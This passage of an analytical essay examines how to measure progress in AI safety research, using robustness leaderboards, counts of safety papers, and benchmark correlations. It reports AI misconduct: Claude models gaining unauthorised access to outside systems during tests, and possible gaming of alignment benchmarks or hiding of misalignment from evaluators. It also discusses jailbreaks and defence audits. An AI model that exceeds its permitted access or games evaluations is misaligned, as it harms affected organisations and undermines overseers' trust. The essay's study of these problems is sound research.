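| To September 2025 | about 10,700 | 66.56% to 73.71% | 0.7 |
| To September 2026 | about 2,800 | no new record by mid-2026 | 0 |

The paper counts in the first two rows are rough. The *RobustBench* page still gave a figure of 3,000 in May 2026, long after the list had passed 13,000, so that figure may already have been out of date in early 2022. If the true number then was 5,000, the gains in the second and third rows would be 1.8 and 0.8 points, and the gain per paper would still have fallen by more than half.

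Robust accuracy rose by about seven points in each of the two middle periods, so the field kept improving until 2024. The later gain was arguably more impressive because it closed 31% of the remaining distance to the human score, compared with 23% for the earlier one. But it took about five times as many papers, so even by that measure the gain per thousand papers fell from about 12% to 3%.

This looks like the fall in research productivity that economists found for computer chips, but the number of papers is a poor measure of effort here. Many of the newer papers concern language models, stolen models or tampered training data, and were never meant to improve a score on small photographs. For that to explain the whole drop from 3.5 points to 0.7, the share of papers aimed at this kind of robustness must have fallen to a fifth of its earlier level. Neither list records what a paper was for,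 so we can't rule that out.

We also can't tell from the lists whether the number of papers is still growing. The Waseda group's count averages about 240 papers a month, close to the average for Carlini's list between early 2022 and September 2025. Growth may have stopped, or the new classifier may be stricter than Carlini was. The two lists don't overlap in time, so we can't compare them to find out which.

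### How much came from data and computing power

Between 2020 and 2024 the overall record rose by 7.8 points, while the best score without added images rose by less than one, so most of the gain depended on extra training images and the computing power to use them. The best entries of 2023 trained on 50 million synthetic images, a thousand times the number in CIFAR-10's training set.

The leaderboard also contains some cleaner comparisons. A large network from 2020 scored 57.14% when trained on the standard images and 65.87% when trained by the same method with extra images. In 2021 the same group trained small, medium and large networks on 100 million synthetic images, and they scored 58.50%, 63.38% and 66.10% respectively.

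Newer methods may not help when the network is small and the data fixed. *Robust Alignment* (2026) lists results for several training methods on one small network. A method from 2020 scored 50.09%, and one from 2023 scored 49.40%. Those are only two methods, though, and some researchers working on this problem try to raise ordinary accuracy without losing robustness.

Robustness research did contribute to the gains, by discovering that synthetic images help and how to train on them. Bartoldson and colleagues matched the previous record with 20% less computing, then beat it by three points using more computing. But part of the gain came from better image generators, which other researchers had built for other reasons and whose papers are not included in the count of robustness papers.

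Adding more data and computing power will not be enough to reach the human score. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that doing so with current methods would take about 10³⁰ calculations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024, even with unlimited training images.

### Defences that failed when others tested them

Researchers usually test their own new defences, and for years many of those tests were too weak. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) states that "most papers that propose defenses are quickly shown to be incorrect". *AutoAdvExBench* cites independent audits that broke eight, nine, ten and thirteen published defences at a time, and puts the total at more than thirty peer-reviewed defences.

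The audit of thirteen defences is the most informative because it was a follow-up. An earlier audit had found that most of the defences at a leading 2018 conference did not make models more robust, but only made their errors harder for standard tests to find. In *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, Carlini (2020) writes that he expected to find a clear improvement two years later. All thirteen defences failed in the same way, even though their authors had argued at length that they had avoided this mistake. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks* that one group of authors had not replied and all the others accepted the result.

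Those thirteen defences and the audit that broke them add fourteen papers to a count, but little or nothing to robust accuracy. Some defences failed almost completely. The leaderboard lists one from a major computer vision conference in 2019 at 0.28% robust accuracy and one from a major machine learning conference in 2020 at 0.26%, compared with 0.00% for an undefended model.

A chart of published scores can be wrong for the same reason. In 2021 a design called Stable Neural ODE scored 71.28% on the leaderboard's own automated test, which would have been a record until 2024. A stronger test lowered the score to 64.20%. The leaderboard had marked the first result as potentially unreliable, but someone who collected only the scores would have recorded a false jump of almost five points in the best result.

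Carlini blames the difficulty of testing defences well, a shortage of qualified reviewers and authors' incentives. Each of the three main machine learning conferences was receiving 50 to 100 papers on new defences, so a few were bound to reach reviewers with no experience of testing them. Authors also had no reason to try hard to break their own defences, since a failed defence is difficult to publish.

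Zhang argues that the incentives favour attacks over defences in general. An attack paper has to show only one failure, while a defence has to withstand every attack its reviewers can think of. Zhang sorted the papers cited in 16 overviews of AI security and found 644 on attacks and 518 on defences, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. Across another 15 surveys, the average ratio was 2.15 to 1. The number of papers on both sides appears to decline after 2022, but Zhang attributes this to the delay before overviews cite new work, which has the same effect as indexing lag.

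The overviews are not a random sample, and several each cover a single type of attack, so the exact ratios don't mean much. Companies also have reasons to keep their defences private. Even so, an analyst who counts all these papers as safety progress is counting more demonstrations of AI systems failing than methods for preventing those failures.

### Language models

Research has since moved from small image classifiers to language models, which have no comparable scoreboard. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, argue that the new problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate. They warn that another decade of work may produce no meaningful progress.

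Researchers using CIFAR-10 agree on what counts as an error and how much an attacker may change an image. A jailbreak succeeds if the model produces something harmful, but "harmful" has no formal definition, and researchers often ask another language model to judge. Those judges make mistakes and may be open to manipulation. There is also no natural limit on what an attacker may write. Automated tests find fewer of the worst failures than human experts do, so a defence that passes them may still be weak. Companies also update their models without notice, so two groups that test a model a month apart may get different results for reasons unrelated to their methods.

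Rando and colleagues accept that newer models are generally harder to break than older ones, but they are concerned with the worst case. They think that whether a determined attacker can get through has barely changed. Suppose 1 attack in 100 succeeds against one model and 1 in 1,000 against its successor. The successor is ten times better on average, but an attacker who can make 5,000 varied attempts will almost certainly succeed against both.

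Rando and colleagues also give arguments against their view. Researchers may simply have moved from toy problems to the real one, which was always going to be harder. Preventing jailbreaks could be easier in one respect, because a model should not explain how to build a bomb in any context, whereas an image classifier has to recognise cats and dogs correctly every time. Several imperfect safeguards together may also reduce the risk enough in practice. Rando and colleagues reply that outsiders can't test such layered systems properly when companies keep them secret.

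The disagreement is hard to settle without an agreed measure. The claim that there has been no progress is a judgement, as the opposite claim would be. Paper counts don't help, because the number of papers on jailbreaks would rise with or without progress.

### Progress that the scoreboard misses

Measuring progress by the gain per thousand papers treats every paper that doesn't raise the record as worthless, which is too harsh. An audit that breaks thirteen defences keeps other people from relying on them, although it adds nothing to the leaderboard. Testing had also improved. Carlini found that ten of the thirteen groups had at least tried to design an attack against their own defence, which few groups had done before.

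Better testing may also soon be much cheaper. In March 2025, the best AI agent in *AutoAdvExBench* broke 21% of the real defences it was given, using their papers and code. Today's models are far more capable. If agents could do most of this work, a conference could ask for an independent audit of every defence before accepting the paper.

Theory can also be worth more than its rank suggests. One small network on the early 2024 list was only 88th of 95, with a robust accuracy of 32.64%. But its authors proved that no attack within the permitted limits could push it below 32.24%. The models above it have higher scores, but most of them come with no such guarantee, and a better attack could lower their scores at any time. (The guarantee is expensive, since the network gets only 44.73% of ordinary images right.)

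Robust accuracy also doesn't measure how much a defence reduces accuracy on ordinary images. The 2018 model classified 87.14% of them correctly, against 94.78% for the leaderboard's undefended model. The current leader gets 93.68%, so the gap has shrunk from 7.6 points to 1.1. The gap would be larger against a more accurate undefended model, but it would still have shrunk.

The measure can also make defences look better than they are, because it covers only one narrow kind of change. Croce and colleagues report that on images covered in heavy simulated fog, the undefended model classified 74.4% correctly, while three robust models classified between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. Robust training does, however, help on average across the kinds of image damage they test.

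Rando and colleagues suggest that authors should state whether they are studying a real security problem or trying to advance scientific understanding, and that reviewers should judge the work accordingly. This would also let analysts compare security papers with how often deployed systems fail, and papers aimed at scientific understanding with progress on well-defined problems such as CIFAR-10, instead of dividing one score by the number of papers on the list.

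## AI safety research: several counts of one field

Adversarial robustness is only one part of AI safety research, and counts of the whole field differ in what else they include. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023, with output growing by 33% a year. A 2026 classification of papers at the three leading machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, found 2,328 safety papers from 2019 to 2026, with the number roughly doubling every year. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) reports 1,178 safety papers from eleven companies and universities.

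### What each count includes

| Count | Period | What it treats as safety | Size | Share of the wider field | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | 2018–2023 | Robustness, bias, explainability, badly specified goals, value alignment | About 45,000 articles | About 2% of AI articles | 33% |
| Three conferences | 2019–2026 | Frontier models and misalignment | 2,328 papers | 0.3% in 2019, 8.3% in 2026 | 109% up to 2025 |
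| Strauss and colleagues | January 2020 to March 2025 | Finding or reducing harms, and making models more reliable | 1,178 papers | 12.5% of generative AI papers at eleven institutions | No figure |
| Organisations and staff | 2025 | Work at organisations that focus on AI safety | About 1,100 full-time staff | No figure | 21% for technical staff |

ETO calls its definition very broad. The prominent research clusters in an earlier edition, *The state of global AI safety research*, include algorithmic fairness, gender bias, explainable machine learning and data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with a model's training data.

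For the conference count, a language model sorted all 55,794 accepted papers into four classes based on their titles and abstracts. The safety class covers frontier models and misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend. Fairness is a separate class, and truthfulness, reliability and explainability together form another, so a study of gender bias is safety research for ETO but not in this count. The conference count puts safety at 0.7% of papers in 2020 and 6.1% in 2025, close to the 0.5% and 6.4% reported in *Whose Safety?*.

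Strauss and colleagues began with 9,439 papers on generative AI. They kept those that contained at least one word from a list that included "safety" but also "evaluation", "testing" and "trust", then used a language model to reject most of these. That left 1,178 papers, or 12.5%. The share is high partly because one of their eight categories, testing and evaluation, includes benchmarks of what models can do, and partly because they chose institutions known for safety research. When they gave each institution credit only for its share of a paper's authors, the count fell from 1,178 to 693.

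ETO's 2% is an average over six years, so safety's share of AI research could have changed a lot in that time. If AI research as a whole grew by about 9% a year, as in the AI Index, and safety research grew by 33% a year, an average of 2% would mean that safety's share rose from about 1.1% in 2018 to 3.0% in 2023.

### How ETO's classifier decides

ETO's staff first read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each one as relevant to safety or not. Other researchers at CSET independently labelled 256 of them and agreed with the first label 75% of the time. Some of that agreement is due to chance. If two people each marked 30% of the articles at random, they would agree on about 58% of them (0.3² + 0.7² = 0.58).

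The staff then wrote 83 rough rules for recognising a safety article, most of them keyword searches. They used the rules to provisionally label a larger set, including 15,000 AI articles that nobody had read, and trained the classifier on those labels. The Emerging Technology Observatory reports that the classifier has 73.1% precision and 79.8% recall against the human labels.

Dividing recall by precision gives 1.09, so the count of 45,000 articles for 2018 to 2023 should be about 9% too high, and the true number would be about 41,000. The net error is small because two larger errors partly cancel. About 12,000 of the counted articles would not be about safety, and the classifier would have missed about 8,000 that are.

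As with CSET's arXiv classifier, precision is probably lower in the full corpus than in the test. ETO drew the test articles partly from safety workshops and similar sources, but in the full corpus the classifier selects only about one AI article in 50. If it wrongly selected 1% of all AI articles, half of its selections would be wrong.

Some of the 83 rules also use an article's publication year. This can be reasonable, because the word "alignment" probably refers to matching up sentences or DNA sequences in an abstract from 2012, but may well refer to AI safety in one from 2023. But a count that uses the year to recognise safety articles is weaker evidence that safety research grew over those years. If there were 1,000 borderline articles in each of 2018 and 2023, and the classifier accepted 20% of the early ones and 40% of the late ones because of their dates, the number accepted would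 rise from 200 to 400 although nothing else had changed.

ETO doesn't say how many rules use the year or how much they matter. The final classifier may not use the year directly, but it was trained on labels that did. Outsiders can check for an effect, because CSET has published a safety classifier's classifications of individual papers in OpenAlex. They could read a sample of papers from an early year and another from a late year, then compare the classifier's precision on each.

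### The falling American share

Three editions of ETO's data give very different figures for the American share of safety research. An article counts for a country if at least one author works at an institution there. The last total in the table is an estimate from the country figures.

| Period | All safety articles | US share | Chinese share | US share of top-cited | Chinese share of top-cited |
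|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | About 30,000 | 40% | 12% | 58% | 20% |
| 2018–2023 | About 45,000 | 30% | 12% | 44% | 18% |
| 2019–2024 | About 56,000 | 21% | 12% | 30% | 16% |

The editions don't reliably show that the United States lost half its lead in two years, because the American counts in the last two are hard to reconcile. The number of American articles fell from about 13,500 (30% of 45,000) to 11,829. The newer period drops 2018 and adds 2024, so American researchers would have had to publish about 1,700 fewer safety articles in 2024 than in 2018. They probably published no more than about 1,700 in 2018, which would leave almost none for 2024. Yet the latest edition shows American output rising by 66% between 2019 and 2024.

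The fall must therefore come largely from changes in the data. Roughly a quarter of the American articles from 2019 to 2023 seem to have dropped out of the American count. The most likely cause is ETO's October 2025 update to the model that matches authors to institutions. As in the AI Index, missing country records lower every country's share. The ten leading countries account for at most 31,796 of the roughly 56,000 articles in the latest edition. Some of the rest come from other countries, but many probably have no country recorded.

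Part of the decline in the American share is real. ETO gives growth from 2019 to 2024 of 365% for China, 139% for Germany, 119% for the United Kingdom and 66% for the United States, the lowest of the ten countries. If each country grew steadily, the American share of the ten countries' articles fell from about 48% in 2019 to 30% in 2024. Extending those growth rates back to 2017 suggests that the American share should have fallen by about a sixth between the first edition and the third, from 40% to about 34%. On that estimate, about six of the nineteen points are real and the other thirteen are an artifact. The estimate is rough because it assumes that missing records affect all ten countries equally.

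### Why one count grows three times as fast

Estimates of 33% and 109% annual growth can both be right. ETO's definition includes large, established subjects such as fairness, explainability and robustness, and many researchers in those subjects would not have called their work AI safety in 2018. Counting older papers on these subjects raises the starting count and lowers the growth rate.

Suppose there were 3,000 papers on those subjects in 2018, growing by 28% a year, and 50 papers on misalignment, growing by 109% a year. Five years later there would be about 10,300 papers on those subjects and 2,000 on misalignment. The combined total would have grown by 32% a year, close to ETO's figure, although misalignment research had grown 40-fold. An analyst would learn very little about misalignment research from the combined count.

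The narrow count could be too high for the opposite reason. The language model classified papers by their titles and abstracts, so adding a sentence about safety to the abstract of an ordinary machine learning paper might move it into the safety class. As with nanotechnology, following a fixed group of authors would help show how much of the growth is relabelling, but the conference count doesn't do this.

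Most of the growth in safety papers came from people outside the established safety organisations. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to an organisation or funder known for safety work. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers whose full text was available had such a link, or 16%. The method misses an estimated 10% of affiliations, which is too few to change this conclusion. The new authors may have brought new work to the field, or they may have started using the term "AI safety" for work they were already doing.

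### Counting people

The 2025 count of organisations and staff avoids some of these problems because it doesn't depend on the wording of abstracts. It lists about 600 full-time staff in technical safety research, up from 300 in 2022, and about 500 in other work such as policy and advocacy, up from 100. Technical staff doubled in those three years, while safety papers at the three conferences rose more than fifteenfold, from 48 to 744.

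The staff count leaves out most of the people who wrote those papers. It covers organisations that focus on safety or contribute a lot to it, so a university researcher who works on jailbreaks in an ordinary computer science department may not appear. It also overcounts safety staff at some broad institutes. The list credited one institute with 25 staff, but a reader who had worked there thought that perhaps a quarter of them worked on the risks in question.

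The growth rate of 21% a year is less reliable than the total. The published list gives each organisation's founding year and a single staff figure. If the curve uses that figure for every year since the founding, it would include 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010, which would overstate the field's past size and understate its growth. The list also includes Apart Research twice, once with 10 staff and once with 40.

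The staff curve flattens in 2025, and one reader thought it looked like an S-curve. But the compiler had finished the list of organisations in September, so it was missing any founded later that year. Indexing lag causes the same false slowdown in paper counts.

### Extending the conference trend

The conference count is the easiest to turn into a forecast because it has a figure for every year.

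| Year | Safety papers | Growth in safety papers | Papers of every kind | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 189% | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 19% | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 55% | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 110% | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 266% | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 101% | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 999 | 34% | 11,979 | 8.3% |

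From 2019 to 2025, the number of safety papers grew from 9 to 744, an average factor of about 2.09 per year. Continuing at that rate would give about 1,550 papers in 2026, 3,240 in 2027, 6,760 in 2028 and 14,100 in 2029, which is more than the 12,249 papers of every kind that the conferences accepted in 2025.

The conferences are growing too, by about 29% a year over the same period, so they might accept around 33,600 papers in 2029. If both trends continued, safety papers would be 42% of the total that year and 111% in 2031. Growth in safety papers therefore has to slow before 2031, even if the conferences keep growing at their recent pace. It would probably slow well before that, since researchers will go on writing about other things. As with Price's forecast for science as a whole, the limit comes from outside the curve, in this case from the number of papers the conferences accept.

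The count also starts from only 9 safety papers in 2019. If there had been 14, the yearly multiple would be 1.94, and if there had been 5, it would be 2.30. The language model judged about 2,700 papers from that year, so misclassifying five of them would be an error rate of only 0.2%.

The 2026 total doesn't yet include NeurIPS, the largest of the three conferences, so the rise of only 34%, from 744 safety papers to 999, doesn't show that the slowdown has begun. NeurIPS accepted roughly 5,300 of the three conferences' 12,249 papers in 2025, which leaves about 6,950 for ICLR and ICML. The three conferences have similar shares of safety papers, so about 6.1% of those, or 420, would have been on safety. Safety papers at ICLR and ICML therefore rose about 2.4-fold between 2025 and 2026, faster than the long-run average. The number at least doubled if safety's share at the two conferences in 2025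 was anywhere between 5% and 7%.

Safety's share of all papers is a better measure of attention than the number of safety papers, and its growth has been slowing for two years. The share grew by a factor of 2.7 in 2024, 1.5 in 2025 and 1.4 in 2026. ICLR and ICML accepted about 70% more papers in 2026 than in 2025, which explains more of that year's rise in safety papers than the growing share does.

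### Research that no conference accepted

The conference count misses much safety research because it leaves out workshop papers, preprints, company reports and blog posts. It includes only nine papers on AI control, the study of how to prevent harm from an AI system that may be working against its users, and five on models that researchers have deliberately given a flaw to study.

These numbers are low partly because some safety research appears as forum posts. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), a LessWrong post by Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, began as a document for the company's staff. It drew on discussions with nineteen named people and was widely read, but the conference count does not include it.

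Databases also miss company research. Strauss and colleagues found no Anthropic papers in OpenAlex, so they collected Anthropic's and OpenAI's papers from the companies' websites. They also saw some evidence that the institutions they studied published less generative AI research in 2024 than in 2023, with the steepest fall at Google DeepMind. They think competition is one possible reason.

The count would also rise if researchers moved from forums to conferences. If 200 groups each write one safety study a year, and the share who submit it to a conference instead of posting it on a forum rises from 10% to 50%, conference submissions would rise from 20 to 100. The new authors' backgrounds suggest that this is not the main cause of the growth, because people who moved from the safety forums would often have links to safety organisations.

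### Safety benchmarks that follow capability

None of these counts measures whether AI systems became safer. Safety benchmarks are the obvious place to look for that. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether these benchmarks measure anything that ordinary tests of ability do not.

They gathered the scores of 26 chat models on tests of general ability, such as mathematics, medical questions and common sense. They combined each model's scores into one capability score using principal component analysis, which finds the single combination of scores along which the models differ most. The capability score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the test scores. They then calculated the rank correlation between the capability score and each safety benchmark, scoring every benchmark so that higher means safer. A correlation of 100% means that both rank the models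 in the same order.

| Benchmark | What it is meant to test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Supervision of AI by people, using long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday morality | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
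| CrowS-Pairs | Social stereotypes | 28.5% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Harmful behaviour in text-based games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |

For comparison, the general ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. The top four benchmarks therefore correlate with general ability at least as strongly as the ability tests typically correlate with one another. A company can usually raise its scores on these benchmarks by training a larger model, without doing any safety research, and then present the result as safety progress. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing.

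The bottom two rows are more worrying because the more capable models did worse on both. By these measures, models became less safe as they became more capable. ETHICS tests whether a model knows what people consider right, while MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test examine how it behaves. A model can get better at knowing what people consider right while its behavior gets worse.

The choice of measure can decide the result. Calibration means that a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. In language models, its correlation with accuracy was 20.1% when measured by one standard error score but 95.5% when measured by the Brier score, because the Brier score also rewards correct answers. A paper that compares models by their Brier scores could report better calibration when the newer models are only more accurate.

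A benchmark with a high correlation may still be useful. Capable models may be safer in some respects, and Ren and colleagues accept that they are less likely to cause accidents by chance. If a model stops giving dangerous medical advice because it has learned more medicine, patients still benefit. The correlation does weaken the claim that safety research produced the improvement. A low correlation does not show whether a benchmark is good. The models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures could be different for today's models.

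A newer problem is that training may teach models to game alignment benchmarks. Ajeya Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is hard to tell whether a company's training has done this or made a model better aligned. Gaming would raise scores even on a benchmark unrelated to general ability.

### Risk reviews and incidents

Companies' assessments of their own models are another kind of evidence. The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is based on eight claims, including that the company's models are unlikely to be able to do much harm covertly and that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely. The company offers four arguments for the second of these claims, but two conclude only that such misalignment is "somewhat unlikely". Several moderate arguments can add up to a strong one if they are independent, but a model that could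 hide its aims from one test might also hide them from the others. One limitation the report lists is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on that report, Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" in its previous report to "low". In the same year, ICLR and ICML accepted more than twice as many safety papers as the year before. One company's rating is thin evidence, but the change is consistent with researchers writing more about safety when the risks grow.

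Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument on behalf of METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarises the review as questioning the methodology but agreeing that the risk is low.

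If the risk is rated low mainly because models can't yet do much harm, it will rise as they improve unless safety research makes up the difference. The review is therefore weak evidence that past safety research has reduced the risk. METR's reviewers also described the review as relatively lightweight and worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or remove passages, although METR says that the company removed nothing and that the conclusions did not change.

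Incidents are more direct evidence, but they are hard to count. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened during cybersecurity tests. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed some transcripts, and the company discovered the fourth case while preparing files for METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

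The number of known incidents therefore rose from three to four because Anthropic looked at more transcripts, much as a database's paper count rises when its operator adds journals. Dividing four by 481 million would not give a failure rate, because in most of those transcripts the model had no chance to break into anything. A useful rate would require a count of the occasions when a model could have done so, and the same search method every year.

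### Areas with no accepted measure

The conference count divides safety papers by subject, so the number of papers in each of the larger areas can be compared with the available measures.

| Area | Papers, 2019–2026 | Available measure | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | None that researchers agree on | Finding nothing wrong proves little |
| Alignment training | 457 | Tests of which answers people prefer | Scores follow general ability |
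| Adversarial robustness | 298 | Robust accuracy | Covers small images, not language models |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | Question-answering tests such as QuALITY | Scores follow general ability |

Alignment training is meant to make a model behave as its developers intend, and scalable oversight means supervising AI systems whose work people can't easily check. Only adversarial robustness, which accounts for 13% of the safety papers, has a long-running public measure that is separate from general ability. The best score on that measure rose until 2024, while the gain per paper fell.

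Interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside a model, is the largest area, with 28% of the papers. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, as saying that it could be used to demonstrate misalignment, but that failing to do so "tells us little". If researchers examine ten models and find a hidden goal in one, they have learned something important about that model but much less about the other nine, because their methods may not be good enough to find what is there. The number of problems found could therefore fall because models have become safer or because they have become harder to interpret.

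Nanda also doubts that any current line of research will provide highly reliable safeguards against AI systems far more capable than people, but he still thinks interpretability is worth investing in for the systems that come before them. Hubinger takes a similar view of alignment as a whole. He considers most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones. The same expert could therefore give different answers about whether safety research has made progress, depending on which systems the question covers.

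Surveys can't yet fill the gap. Henry cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers in which between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. Because wording shifted the result by 13 points, a later survey would have to use exactly the same question to show a trend, and even then it would measure opinion.

One possible measure of progress in interpretability is the share of flaws a team can find in models where another team has planted them. Researchers could repeat the test each year with more capable models. They would also need some models without a planted flaw, so that a team could not score well by reporting a problem every time. A planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arose by accident in training, so even a perfect score would not show that a real model was safe.
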